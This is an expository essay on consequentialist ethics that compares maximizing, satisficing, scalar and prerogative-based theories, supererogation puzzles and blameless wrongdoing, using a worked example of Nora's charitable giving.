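Chappell's deontic pluralism is an attempt to keep what is right in all three kinds of consequentialism. He thinks that "ought" and "right" have several legitimate senses, and that much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. His package has three parts:

- The scalar view is correct about moral reasons. The better an outcome, the more reason there is to bring it about.
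- The maximizing view is correct about what people ought to do in the sense of what they have most reason to do.
- The satisficing view is correct about obligation, which he understands as the minimum that a decent person must do to avoid deserving blame.

Nora therefore ought to do D in the sense that she has most reason to do it. If her willpower ceiling is 1, as in the satisficing example, she meets her obligations by doing B, C or D. She also has more reason to do C than B, even though neither is required. These claims are consistent, and unlike Norcross's standard, they don't change with the people she associates with.

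Chappell has to reject the idea of a single basic kind of wrongness that can't be defined in other terms, which Derek Parfit expressed as "mustn't-be-done". If this property existed, we would expect the strength of people's reasons to jump at the line between right and wrong, and bystanders to take special care to stop anyone from crossing it. The case of Smith and Jones shows that consequentialists can accept neither implication. Chappell concludes that Norcross's arguments succeed against this kind of wrongness but don't refute the kinds that can be defined.

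He thinks both the ideal and the minimum are useful. We hold other people to the minimum, and don't usually feel entitled to ask a neighbour exactly how much she gave to charity last year. We also need a minimum for ourselves, because we will often fall short of the best and should have a standard below which we refuse to sink. He thinks there is no further standard between the two for how high Nora should aim, although the more good she does the better.

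This doesn't resolve every disagreement. A maximizer who thinks that Nora would deserve blame for doing C still disagrees with Chappell about obligation, even if her view is relabelled. And because Chappell thinks people have most reason overall to do what is best, he has to say that Nora makes a kind of mistake, though a blameless one, if she does C to save herself 8 units. Someone who thinks she could reasonably keep those 8 units will want to say more than that she is blameless.

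## Letting the agent's own costs count

Nora would be 8 units worse off if she did D instead of C. Chappell's theory counts willpower rather than those 8 units, and the maximizing rule gives them no extra weight, so a gain of 9 units for strangers outweighs them. A rule that gave her own losses extra weight could permit her to do C even though D has better consequences.

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) proposed an influential rule of this kind, the "agent-centred prerogative", which compares how much good a better act would do with how much it would cost the agent. He rejects the idea of a "protected zone", in which people would have to produce the best results for, say, half their time and could do anything they liked in the other half, because it would split everyone into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist and put no limit on what the egoist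 could do.

### Six times the extra sacrifice

Let c(x) be the cost of act x to the agent, and let M be a number that limits how much extra weight she may give to her own interests. Scheffler's rule is then:

An act a in S is permissible if and only if every act b in S with V(b) > V(a) satisfies V(b) − V(a) ≤ M × (c(b) − c(a)).

An act may therefore fall short of a better one by up to M times the extra sacrifice that the better one requires. Suppose M is 6. Nora may do C, because D is 12 units better and would cost her 8 more, which allows a shortfall of 48. She may also do B, which is 32 units worse than C and 44 worse than D, since the rule allows shortfalls of 48 and 96. But it would be wrong for her to do A and keep everything, because B is 38 units better and costs her only 2, which allows a shortfall of just 12. E is also wrong, because C does more good at the same cost, so the rule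 allows no shortfall.

Other values of M give different results:

| M | Permissible acts |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | D |
| From 1.5 to just under 4 | C, D |
| From 4 to just under 19 | B, C, D |
| 19 or more | A, B, C, D |

Scheffler says the mathematical precision is artificial and he only wanted a rough working model. In Nora's case a rough multiplier is enough, because anything from 4 to just under 19 matches ordinary opinion. E is wrong at every value of M, and it would still be wrong if the worse charity improved until E was better than B, a result that no cut-off on total value could give.

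The rule also does better than satisficing when there are only two options. Someone who can save two strangers by dying may refuse, because refusing falls one life short of the best outcome and the rule allows a shortfall of up to six. He would have to die only if he could save at least eight. Portmore's man may keep his blood, since he falls short by a single utile. If Nora had to choose between D and keeping everything, she could keep everything, because the shortfall of 82 is less than six times the 18 units she would give up. Keeping everything (A) becomes wrong only when she can do a lot of good at little loss to herself, as she can with B.

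### Portmore's two rankings

Portmore reaches similar verdicts in a different way. He thinks people's own interests give them non-moral reasons that can stop a moral reason from becoming a requirement. On his view, an act is wrong only if some alternative has both more moral reason and more reason overall in its favour.

Portmore's handbook chapter gives a utilitarian version. Moral reasons depend only on what happens to other people, while reasons overall depend on everyone's utility, with the agent's own multiplied by, say, ten. With a multiplier of 6, Nora's acts score as follows:

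| Act | Moral ranking: benefit to others | Overall ranking: benefit to others minus 6 × her cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep everything | 0 | 0 |
| B: give a little | 40 | 28 |
| C: give much | 80 | 20 |
| D: give nearly all | 100 | −8 |
| E: give as much as C to a worse charity | 40 | −20 |

B beats A on both rankings, and C beats E on both, so A and E are wrong. D ranks above C morally but below it overall, so neither makes the other wrong. The same is true of B and C, and of B and D. Nora may therefore do B, C or D.

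If Nora had only one ranking to maximize, given by the figures in the last column, she would have to do B, and giving more would be wrong. Scheffler avoids this by allowing people to give their own interests extra weight without requiring them to, and Portmore avoids it by keeping the moral ranking alongside the overall one.

### Preferring other people's lesser good

Ordinary morality also seems to let people give their own interests less weight than other people's. Theodore Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, illustrates this with two cases. In the first, Gallant would enjoy going to the cinema but stays at home, which affects nobody else. This may be foolish, but it isn't immoral. In the second, Goofus rips up a ticket that only Gallant can use, out of spite. This is wrong, although Gallant loses the same pleasure.

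Someone might say that Gallant did nothing wrong in the first case because he didn't want to go. Sider replies that even if Gallant did want to go, staying home would be odd or irrational but not immoral.

Sider's self-other utilitarianism makes an act wrong only if some alternative produces both more utility overall and more utility for people other than the agent. It permits an agent either to suffer great pain to spare someone else a minor inconvenience or to avoid the pain. A rule telling agents to maximize the good of everyone except themselves would require the agent to suffer it.

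This rule gives Nora no permission to do C, since D is better overall and better for others. It does permit her to sacrifice too much. Suppose she could also give away her rent money, which would benefit others by 105 units and cost her 28. Call this act G. Its net value is 77, so D is better overall, but G is better for other people. The rules now give four different answers:

| Rule | Permissible acts |
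|---|---|
| Maximizing consequentialism | D |
| Scheffler's prerogative (M = 6) | B, C, D |
| Self-other utilitarianism | D, G |
| Portmore's two rankings (own costs × 6) | B, C, D, G |

Scheffler's formula forbids G because D is better and would cost Nora less. The formula is therefore harsher than ordinary opinion about people who give up their own good for someone else's lesser good. Portmore's example is giving your last two aspirins to someone whose headache is slightly less severe than yours, which hardly anyone would call wrong.

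Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, argues that Sider's attempt fails and that no recognizably act-utilitarian theory could make room for the asymmetry. Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, thinks Sider does get the theory he wanted, which requires agents to maximize everyone's welfare except their own. But she agrees with Splawn that it misses some common-sense intuitions about the asymmetry.

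### Whether this is still maximizing

*Position‐relative consequentialism, agent‐centered options, and supererogation* (Portmore 2003) claims that a theory can require people always to produce the best available state of affairs and still let them choose between their own interests and the greater good, depending on how it ranks outcomes.

The two-ranking view keeps the maximizing rule that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, but it changes how outcomes are ranked. One outcome ranks higher than another only if it is better both for other people and in the total that gives the agent's interests extra weight. The ranking therefore depends on who is choosing. Suppose that either you or two strangers can survive. If you are choosing, neither outcome ranks above the other, so you may save yourself. If a bystander is choosing, the strangers' survival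 ranks higher, so she must save them.

From Nora's position, B, C and D are all at the top because none of them ranks above another. This resembles the gaps in value we considered earlier, but it arises because two precise scales rank the acts differently, not because the acts are hard to compare.

Whether the view counts as maximizing depends on whether a ranking of this sort is a ranking of how good the consequences are. Sider thinks his rankings are not, because they differ from person to person, whereas overall betterness is impersonal. He still calls his theory utilitarian because the right act is the maximal one on some suitable scale. On the definition we started with, maximizing consequentialism forbids any act whose consequences are worse than those of an alternative. Portmore's view permits C, although D has better consequences, so it doesn't meet that definition.

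Portmore could reply that the definition is too narrow, and that consequentialism needs only some ranking of outcomes. But we can adjust rankings to fit many different moral opinions. His handbook chapter gives 500 times the weight to any harm the agent causes by breaking a moral constraint, so the theory forbids murdering one person even to prevent a few hundred murders. If that also counts as maximizing, we learn very little about which acts a theory permits by calling it "maximizing".

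### A nephew and $10,000

Scheffler's rule depends only on the size of the losses, whoever causes them. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), objects that it therefore allows people to do harm for their own benefit as well as to let harm happen. Most people think you needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M has to be large enough to let you keep the money. But then you may apparently also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because in both cases you end up $10,000 better off and someone else dies.

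Scheffler answers in an essay added to the revised edition of his book. He points out that $10,000 is not the whole cost or benefit in either case. People usually mind giving up money they have more than missing out on money they never had. A murderer also has to live with fear, shame and self-loathing, and risks prison and the loss of everyone who loves him. For a normal person, killing the uncle wouldn't be worth it even apart from morality, so refraining isn't a sacrifice.

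This answer works for most people, but not for someone who could kill without a qualm and was sure of escaping punishment. That person would be permitted to kill, while people with scruples would not. Scheffler suggests that a murder might not be good for such a person even if he felt no remorse, but a moral theory shouldn't have to rely on that. Scheffler also argues that a society in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic, unlike one in which they rarely spent large sums on saving strangers. That is true, but the rule applies to individual acts, and one secret murder would not have those effects.

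His other suggestion is a "no-harm" prerogative, which allows people to give their own interests extra weight only if they don't harm anyone in pursuing less than the best outcome. It makes the murder wrong and still allows Nora to do B, C or D. But it may be hard to justify. If harming people for your own advantage is worse than letting them come to harm for the same advantage, then harming seems to be worse in general. That would be a reason to forbid it even when it would have the best results, which Scheffler doesn't want to do. He once thought this objection decisive, but later decided that someone could support the narrower ban without thinking that harming is worse in general, by weighing the bad effects of harmful behaviour against what agents would lose by giving it up.

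The no-harm version has an odd result, which Scheffler accepts. Suppose Edward has three options. He can do what he most wants, with poor results for others, he can do more good at some cost to himself, by a method that harms someone, or he can produce the best outcome by making an extraordinary sacrifice. Under this version, he may choose the worst of these outcomes or the best, but not the one in between.

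Portmore's multiplier of 500 also rules out the murder. If the nephew's own interests count ten times, he may kill his uncle only if the money is worth at least fifty lives to him. But Portmore's adjusted theory sometimes forbids the act with the best consequences, whereas Scheffler finds it deeply plausible that people may always do what is best overall.

### Reasons that permit without requiring

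Kagan raises a more basic question about how reasons could make an act optional. Thomas Nagel, whom he discusses, holds that people's own projects give them reasons that sometimes outweigh the reason to promote the general good. This can explain why Nora may do C, but not why she may do D. If her reasons for C are stronger, D seems to disregard them. Heyd claims instead that the two kinds of reason can't be compared in strength. This explains why people may choose either way, but leaves unclear why they ever have to help, even when the sacrifice is negligible.

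Nora's case illustrates Nagel's difficulty. Suppose we count her own costs w times and require her to follow the balance of reasons. She must then do D when w is below 2.5, C when it is between 2.5 and 5, B when it is between 5 and 20, and A when it is above 20. She has a choice only if w is exactly 2.5, 5 or 20. Kagan made this complaint in *The Limits of Morality*, arguing that if you may choose between one unit for yourself and ten for others, you should surely still have a choice if the ten became nine or eleven.

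In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurka describes Derek Parfit's response that the two reasons have no precise weights, so neither is stronger in a whole range of cases. Hurka and Esther Shubert (2012) doubt that the permission to do less than the best depends on anything so obscure. It seems Nora could still have a choice even if every moral truth were exact.

Portmore's two rankings don't need imprecision, but Hurka thinks they can look ad hoc. It isn't obvious why one set of reasons should count twice, once in the overall ranking and again on its own. The rankings also have an awkward result for D, giving nearly all of Nora's bonus. If her costs count six times, she has most reason overall to do B. D is then morally permissible and morally better than B, but it goes against the balance of her reasons.

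Portmore's later reply appeals to longer courses of action, as maximalism does. He argues that reason supports lives that strike a reasonable balance between altruism and self-interest, which can be arranged in many equally good ways. Someone can rationally volunteer at a food bank today and relax tomorrow, or the other way round. Nora could do D with this bonus and keep more of the next. But Hurka points out that, on this view, a saint who never takes a day off leads an irrational life, although nearly every day of it is rational. The view also implies that giving up your life to save two strangers is irrational, as Portmore accepts. Many people would find it hard to say that such heroes act against reason.

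A different solution is to distinguish a reason's power to require an act from its power to justify one, that is, to make it permissible, as Joshua Gert (2004) does. Hurka and Shubert apply a similar idea to sacrifice by giving the permission to look after your own interests a weight of its own. This permission can outweigh a duty to help others, and when it does, you may either help or decline.

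Suppose that Nora's permission to avoid losing one unit is exactly six times as strong as her duty to give someone else one unit. If she does C instead of D, she saves 8 units and others lose 20, so her permission outweighs the duty, as it would if they lost 19 or 21. It also lets her choose B over C, which saves her 8 units while others lose 40. But keeping everything instead of doing B would save her only 2 units while others lose 40, so the duty outweighs the permission. She may not choose E over C either, because that would save her nothing. She may therefore do B, C or D. We don't need a second ranking to explain why D is permissible, because a permission to keep her money can't oblige her to keep it.

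This is in effect Scheffler's rule, which he and Kagan also state in terms of losses to other people. The rule doesn't need imprecise weights, and it can allow her to do G if we add a permission to neglect her own good. One objection is that it gives her no reason of her own to look after herself. Her only reason would come from an impartial duty to promote everyone's good, so someone who carelessly harmed only himself would be failing morally, not just being foolish. Defenders could add a non-moral reason for self-interest that doesn't affect what is morally permissible, but they would then need two kinds of reason as well as a permission.

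The strength of the permission can also vary with the loss. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes a prerogative in which the weight of a cost isn't proportional to its size. Hurka suggests that you might have to accept a headache if others would gain at least five times as much, but not the loss of your legs unless they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. Perhaps morality can never require anyone to accept certain costs, such as being tortured to death. A sliding scale could give Nora a weaker permission, because her losses are fairly small. If her permission were only three times as strong as her duty, she could still do C or D, but B would be wrong.

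## Doing more than duty requires

If Nora's own costs count six times, as in Scheffler's rule, she may do B, C or D. D is then supererogatory, because it is better than another act she may do and she doesn't have to do it. Many philosophers have doubted that any act can be supererogatory.

Urmson thought it obvious that some acts go beyond duty. *Saints and Heroes* (Pybus, 1982) explains what he meant by "saint" and "hero". A saint acts far beyond the limits of duty, either by controlling contrary inclinations or without effort, like someone who volunteers to give medical aid in a city struck by plague. A hero does so by controlling fear, or again without effort, like a soldier who falls on a grenade. Urmson thought that none of the main moral theories of his time easily accommodated such acts, although consequentialism came closest. The Polish philosopher Tadeusz Kotarbiński had already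 argued in 1914 that utilitarianism had no room for them.

### If it is better, why isn't it required?

In 1975 Joseph Raz asked how people could be permitted not to do what reason requires of them. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz traces the puzzle to the principle that an act is obligatory if there is more reason to do it than to do any alternative. If a soldier has more reason to fall on a grenade than to do anything else, falling on it is his duty, so he can't go beyond his duty by doing it. The maximizing rule has the same effect, since it makes an act obligatory if its consequences are better than those of every alternative.

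A theory that leaves room for supererogation must allow two permissible acts, one morally better than the other. An ordinary tie does not meet this condition. A customer who likes two flavours of ice cream equally may choose either, but, as *Supererogation and Consequentialism* points out, neither choice is morally better, so neither is supererogatory.

### Equal totals, unequal generosity

Zimmerman defends using one set of values to determine duty and another to determine which permissible acts are morally better, an approach Vallentyne found highly implausible. Two acts can then tie on the first set while one is better on the second. Zimmerman thinks people already rely on such a double standard when they tell someone that he ought to do something but doesn't have to.

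The good of other people is an obvious candidate for the second set of values, and some philosophers define supererogatory acts as those that are better for others. Suppose Nora could do D and also sell her guitar for the charity, which would raise the benefit to others from 100 to 112 and her own loss from 18 to 30. The net value would still be 82, so the maximizing rule would permit her to keep the guitar or sell it, but selling it looks more admirable. On this view, selling it is supererogatory and D alone is merely permissible.

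People think Nora goes beyond her duty when she does D instead of C, but here D is the least she may do and C is still wrong. Her option also depends on a tie, so it would disappear if selling the guitar did slightly more or less good. If the soldier's life counts the same as anyone else's, falling on the grenade ties with standing still only if it saves exactly one other person. If it saves two, he has to do it. So a sacrifice like his is optional only when it does no good overall.

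Zimmerman also claims, more broadly, that any theory of obligation can probably be stated as a maximizing theory. For example, a theory on which people must obey God requires them to maximize their compliance with God's commands. Similarly, a satisficer could be said to maximize a value with only two levels, "good enough" and "not good enough", and to use the full ranking to decide which acts go beyond duty. If "maximizing" is this broad, it leaves room for supererogation, but the rule that forbids Nora to do C still doesn't.

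### Both children or neither

Slater's objection to Chappell borrowed a case from Joe Horton, in which you can save one child or two from a collapsing building and either rescue would crush your arms. In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), Horton used the case to show that three plausible claims lead to an implausible conclusion:

1. You may save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great.
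2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving both costs no more.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.

It follows that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. If you dislike one of the children and are willing to lose your arms only for the other, then it seems you ought to let both die.

Nora faces the same problem if her own interests count for enough. With M = 20, Scheffler's rule permits A, B, C and D but not E. If an old friend runs the worse charity and Nora is willing to give only to that charity, then by Horton's third claim she ought to keep her money, although other people would be 40 units better off if she did E.

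The problem also arises under a less lenient rule. With M = 6, it occurs once the worse charity has improved and E is worth 40, because E is then better than B but still wrong. Theories that set a cut-off on total value avoid the problem only by permitting the waste.

Horton rejects the first claim for anyone who is willing to make the sacrifice. If you are prepared to lose your arms for one child, you can't use that loss as a reason not to save both, so you must. If you aren't going to save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

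Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for this solution. People who make a sacrifice to help others must have been willing to make it. Horton's view implies that they were required to make it, so nobody ever performs a supererogatory sacrifice. Horton accepts this and suggests that supererogation might instead concern which sacrifices people are willing to make. The solution also seems to require less of selfish people. Suppose you are willing to lose your arms for the children but also willing to keep your arms, and you keep them. Someone else never considers helping. Horton's view implies that you acted wrongly and the other person didn't.

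Pummer rejects the third claim instead. In his example, one button saves a hundred children, and another saves the same hundred and also a different child's foot. If you press either, you will die in agony. It is permissible to press neither. Pressing the first button is wrong, because you could have saved the foot as well without sacrificing anything more. But it would be absurd to conclude that if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die.

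He proposes a conditional permission, under which if you aren't going to do the best act, you may do the next best one or do nothing. Saving only one child is still wrong, just as murdering someone gently is wrong even though a person who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently. But people who have ruled out saving both aren't morally discouraged from saving one. Similarly, with M = 20, if Nora isn't going to give anything to the better charity, she may keep everything or do E.

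This seems a better solution than Horton's, because it explains what is wrong with E without implying that Nora's friend should hope that she gives nothing. It also has the practical consequence, which both philosophers accept, that it can be wrong to give to a much less effective charity even when it is permissible to give nothing.

### Lunch or a life

Frances Kamm described a related puzzle in 1985. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you could save someone's life by making a great sacrifice. You may do nothing rather than save the life, because the sacrifice is so great, and you may save the life rather than keep your promise. But you may not do nothing rather than keep your promise.

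This is strange if permissibility is like height. Someone who is at least as tall as Ann, when Ann is at least as tall as Ben, must be at least as tall as Ben. But Scheffler's rule gives the same pattern when Nora has only two of her acts to choose from. With M = 6:

| Nora's only options | Shortfall of the worse act | Shortfall the rule allows | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 82 | 108 | Either |
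| B or D | 44 | 96 | Either |
| A or B | 38 | 12 | Only B |

She may keep everything rather than give nearly all, and she may give nearly all rather than a little, but she may not keep everything rather than give a little. The small gift corresponds to the lunch, because giving it is a duty that costs her very little.

Kamm's explanation is that acts can be ranked in two ways. Morality demands more effort to keep the promise than to save the life, but saving the life may take precedence over more alternatives. Muñoz objects that this fails when we combine Kamm's case with Horton's. Suppose you can keep the promise, do nothing, lose your arms to save one person, or lose your arms to save two. If saving one has a stronger justification than keeping the promise, anything that made saving one wrong would also make keeping the promise wrong. But being able to save two doesn't make it wrong to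 keep the promise. So Kamm's view would allow you to lose your arms to save one person when you could have saved two.

### Reasons and prerogatives

Muñoz argues that Raz's puzzle, Horton's and Kamm's have the same source, which is the assumption that a single scale determines what people may do. He adds prerogatives, which, like the permission that Hurka and Shubert describe, can justify an act but never count in favour of it. An act is wrong only if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the reasons and prerogatives for the act combined. He gives Horton's case these illustrative weights:

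| Act | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Save neither child | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

Saving neither is permissible, because its combined weight of 11 is more than the 10 in favour of saving both. Saving one is wrong, because the 10 in favour of saving both outweighs its 5. Yet there is more reason to save one child than to save neither, so a wrong act can be better than a permissible one. Saving both is supererogatory, because there is more reason to do it than either alternative, but not enough to make it a duty.

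In Kamm's case, no single weight for doing nothing will work, because it would have to be large when the alternative is saving a life and negligible when the alternative is lunch. Muñoz answers that prerogatives depend on how much worse off one act would leave you than another. Saving the life would crush your arms and going to lunch wouldn't, so you have a prerogative to do nothing rather than save the life, but not rather than keep your promise. Scheffler's formula already works this way, since it multiplies the difference between how well off two acts would leave you. That is why it produced Kamm's pattern for Nora.

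A case from Dale Dorsey shows that costs alone don't explain when you may do less than the best. You could beat up a stranger named Roy, take his money, and spend it on either a car for yourself or a charity that will save ten lives. Suppose you needn't give up a car to save the ten, and you may rob Roy to save them. You still may not rob him for the car, although leaving him alone also costs you a car. The case of the nephew and his uncle raises the same problem. Muñoz answers by denying that people have a prerogative to violate rights for their own benefit, so his solution needs a theory of rights as well as an account of costs.

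The solution also gives up expansion consistency, as views with gaps in the ranking do. When you can only save one child or do nothing, both are permissible, but once you can also save both children, saving only one becomes wrong while doing nothing remains permissible. Seth Lazar and Christian Barry explain this by saying that the second child's presence creates a new reason against saving only the first. Muñoz replies that we don't need new reasons, because the comparison between saving one and saving both already explains why saving only one is wrong. He adds that their explanation can't cover Kamm's case. Once you have promised to have lunch, doing nothing and saving the life both break the promise, so the promise gives you the same new reason against each, yet only doing nothing becomes wrong.

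### Gifts that cost nothing

These solutions make acts supererogatory because the agent gives something up to do them. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* discusses a counterexample from Michael Ferry. You see a book on sale and buy it for a friend, who will love it, and you will enjoy giving it. This seems kind but not obligatory. But buying the book is better for both of you, so it ranks higher on both of Portmore's rankings, which makes it obligatory. Scheffler's rule also makes it obligatory, because you lose nothing by doing it.

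Portmore replies that some moral reasons favour an act without being able to require it, much like Vallentyne's non-insistent reasons. But if all reasons to help people were like this, you would be permitted to let a stranger die to avoid a trivial inconvenience. James Dreier suggests that reasons of justice can require acts but reasons of beneficence can't. That would make famine relief optional, which anyone who thinks Nora must do at least B would reject. It is also hard to see how a consequentialist could explain the division, since consequences are supposed to settle the moral status of every act.

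Heroes create a different problem for theories based on the agent's sacrifice. They often say that they couldn't have lived with themselves if they had done nothing. If that is true, refusing would have been worse for them as well as for others, so Portmore's rankings would make their heroism a duty. Someone with a weaker conscience, who could refuse without regret, would be free to do so. Some philosophers accept this result, but Pummer found the same oddity in Horton's solution.

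### Falling short of duty

Other philosophers deny that anything is supererogatory. Chopra's *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'* (1963) defended the old division of acts into duties, indifferent acts and wrongs, and Pybus argued that Urmson's cases fit within it. Urmson accepted that heroes may think it their duty to act as they do.

Fritts and Miller (2020), in *Must we be perfect?*, defend the view that the best act is always obligatory, though several acts may tie for best. They don't base this on consequentialism. They point out that a good act that isn't required may fall a little short of duty rather than go beyond it, and they call such acts "subobligations". If people ought to give to the charity that does the most good, a gift to a less effective one may still be good. On this account, Nora does something good when she does C, but less than duty requires.

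They argue that the main moral theories don't generate a category of acts beyond duty. On one reading of Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it out of duty, so going beyond duty couldn't add any worth. Utilitarianism requires the best results, which leaves nothing better to do. They also doubt that rule utilitarianism allows for such acts, though it looks more promising. Suppose a rule tells people to give 20% of their income, because giving more would tire them out and make them resentful. If Mary would react that way, giving more would do less good. If she wouldn't, the reason for the rule doesn't apply to her, and she seems obliged to give more.

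That last argument works against someone who treats the rule as a shortcut to the best act. It has less force against Hooker, who holds that the rules themselves determine what is wrong. Under the best rules, giving more than 20% might be praiseworthy but not required. The utilitarian argument also has the maximizing rule as a premise, so it can't persuade people who reject that rule because of cases like Nora's.

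Fritts and Miller have a stronger point when they say that belief in supererogation comes mostly from judgements about particular cases, and that a theory without it is simpler. We chose M = 6 because it matches ordinary opinion about Nora, and nothing else in the theory explains why M should be 6. But simplicity alone favours the scalar view even more, since that view leaves out duty as well as supererogation.

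Dorsey offers maximizers a compromise. He counts an act as supererogatory if reason, all things considered, doesn't require it and it is morally better than something else the agent could reasonably do. Morality could then require Nora to do D even though doing it goes beyond what reason requires. *Supererogation and Consequentialism* objects that people don't use "duty" to mean whatever reason requires. "You must go to the dentist" can express a requirement of reason, but "you have a duty to go to the dentist" means something else. People who praise Nora for D usually also think that C isn't wrong, and Dorsey's account doesn't support that judgment.

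### Which views leave room

The table shows which of Nora's five acts are supererogatory on each view, based on that view's own ranking of which acts are morally better.

| View | Permissible acts | Supererogatory acts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing consequentialism | D | None |
| Gaps in the ranking (margin of 15) | C, D | None |
| Satisficing (35% of the best) | B, C, D, E | B, C, D |
| Chappell's rule (ceiling of 1) | B, C, D | C, D |
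| Scalar consequentialism | No fixed set | None |
| Scheffler's rule (M = 6) | B, C, D | C, D |
| Portmore's two rankings (own costs × 6) | B, C, D | C, D |

Gaps in the ranking let Nora choose between C and D, but only because neither is better, so she can't go beyond her duty. Satisficing allows supererogation, but it wrongly counts B as supererogatory because B is better than E, although B does other people no more good than E and leaves Nora with more money. The exception for choices with no best act has a similar fault. If John may stop at feeding a million people, he goes beyond his duty by saying "two million", which takes no more effort.

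Grigore, in *Utilitarianism, Consequentialism and Making Room for Supererogation*, argues that theories of this kind also change the concept they are meant to save. On the ordinary view, duty sets a threshold and a supererogatory act rises above it. Scheffler's rule sets no threshold on the scale of overall good, and people who make sacrifices decline to use their permission to favour themselves. Grigore is right that the rule sets no such threshold. In Nora's case, B is the least good act she may do, and C and D are better, but B is not a threshold because the improved version of E is also better than B and is wrong.

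## Wrong acts and blameworthy acts

Hardly anyone would reproach Nora for giving much of her bonus to a good charity (C), and many people would take this as evidence that C isn't wrong. A maximizer can instead say that C is wrong but doesn't deserve blame. Suppose that, under plausible norms of blame, Nora deserves blame only for keeping everything (A) or for giving to the worse charity (E). She can then do B, C or D without deserving blame, although only D is permissible.

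### Useful blame and deserved blame

Sidgwick thought that when utilitarians praise a quality, they should consider mainly how useful the praise would be, not how useful the quality is. Smart also treated praise and blame as acts with their own consequences. On this view, it is wrong for Nora's friends to scold her for C if they could do something better. So scolding her can be wrong even if C was wrong.

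In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) adds that blame may become less effective if people use it too often. Consequentialism may therefore imply that we should blame people only for acts they believe will make the outcome much worse. If "much worse" means at least 50 units worse, we should blame Nora only for A and E.

But useful blame isn't always deserved. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, points out that it may be useful to blame an innocent person to set an example, though that person wouldn't be blameworthy. In other cases, someone may deserve blame even though it would be best to say nothing.

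Wrongness and blameworthiness can even sort Nora's acts in nearly opposite ways. Suppose she resents being called selfish but can't bear to hear that she almost did the best thing. Suppose also that her richer colleagues would be ashamed to hear anyone criticize a person who had given nearly everything.

| Act | Maximizing rule | Does she deserve blame? | Would blaming her do good? |
|---|---|---|---|
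| A: keep everything | Wrong | Yes | No, she would refuse to give next time too |
| B: give a little | Wrong | No | No, she would stop giving |
| C: give much | Wrong | No | Yes, she would do D next time |
| D: give nearly all | Permissible | No | Yes, her colleagues would give more |
| E: give as much as C to a worse charity | Wrong | Yes | Yes, she would change charities |

A maximizer who wants to reassure Nora about C has to mean that she doesn't deserve blame for it. If he means only that reproaching her would do no good, he could say the same about A.

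### A standard and a method

One reason someone might not deserve blame for a wrong act comes from the distinction between a standard for judging acts and a method of choosing them. R. Eugene Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction in reply to critics who rejected act-utilitarianism because people have trouble applying it to real choices. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that separate the standard from the method "indirect utilitarianism". Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure that relies mostly on rules.

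Richard Arneson and others use such a distinction to excuse people. On their view, someone who does the wrong act is not to blame if she is following the rules that are best for her to follow. So Nora is not to blame for doing C if she does it because "give as much as in C" is the strictest rule she could keep.

This excuse is weaker when someone has the time and information to do better. Mulgan imagines Affluent, a well-off woman who already gives a lot to charity and can afford either another donation to an aid organization or music lessons for her children. She pays for the lessons, although she knows the donation would do far more good. In one version she has from Sunday evening until Friday to think about it. Mulgan argues that even Hare, who wanted people to rely mostly on simple rules, would have to tell her to donate, because the rules are a substitute for careful thought when it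 isn't practical.

A defender could reply that people who reconsider a rule whenever they have a free evening don't really have a rule. That may excuse Nora if she has adopted a rule, but she may do C simply because she wants to keep the 8 units.

### Clare and her child

Parfit's defence covers people who knowingly do less than the best because of what they care about. Robert Adams had already discussed judging motives by their usefulness in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), where he notes that Bentham thought motives good or bad only because of their effects. Parfit asks what would happen if we were all "pure do-gooders", always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Most of our happiness comes from acting on other strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. He thinks the outcome would probably be worse if we lost these desires, even if each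 of our acts were the best available. Consequentialism would then imply that we shouldn't turn ourselves into pure do-gooders, even though people with better motives will sometimes knowingly do what is worse.

Parfit imagines Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. She loves her child, so she benefits him. As a consequentialist, she may believe that she acts wrongly. But her love is part of one of the best possible sets of motives, so it would be wrong for her to get rid of it. She concludes that she doesn't deserve blame and shouldn't feel remorse. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing".

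One objection is that Clare could have helped the stranger. Her failure to help was a separate and voluntary act, unlike the pain that a surgeon can't avoid causing. Clare answers that she would have acted differently only if her motives had been different, and that things would then have gone worse on the whole. Her answer is weaker if she could have overcome her love by an effort of will. In that case, she claims only that this would have been very hard and that she is bad only "in a very weak sense".

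Clare would also believe that she acts wrongly in Parfit's example, where she saves her child's life instead of the lives of several strangers. She would think the strangers' deaths a much worse outcome, and her moral theory implies that causing the worse outcome is wrong. Her reason for not feeling remorse concerns the motive she acted on, so it doesn't cast doubt on her belief that the act is wrong.

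Parfit rejects the principle that an act can't be wrong if it comes from a motive that the agent ought to have and ought not to lose. Accepting it would be simpler, since Clare would then do nothing wrong, and it would make more acts permissible. In Parfit's counterexample, a criminal will kill Parfit's children unless he lets the criminal film him doing something obscene, so he ought to agree. The criminal then threatens to wreck his career with the film unless he helps with minor crimes. He could escape this threat by giving up his career, but then the criminal would kill the children. He therefore ought to remain someone who will give in to the blackmail. But if he refused to help, he would lose only his career, so it is still wrong for him to help with the crimes.

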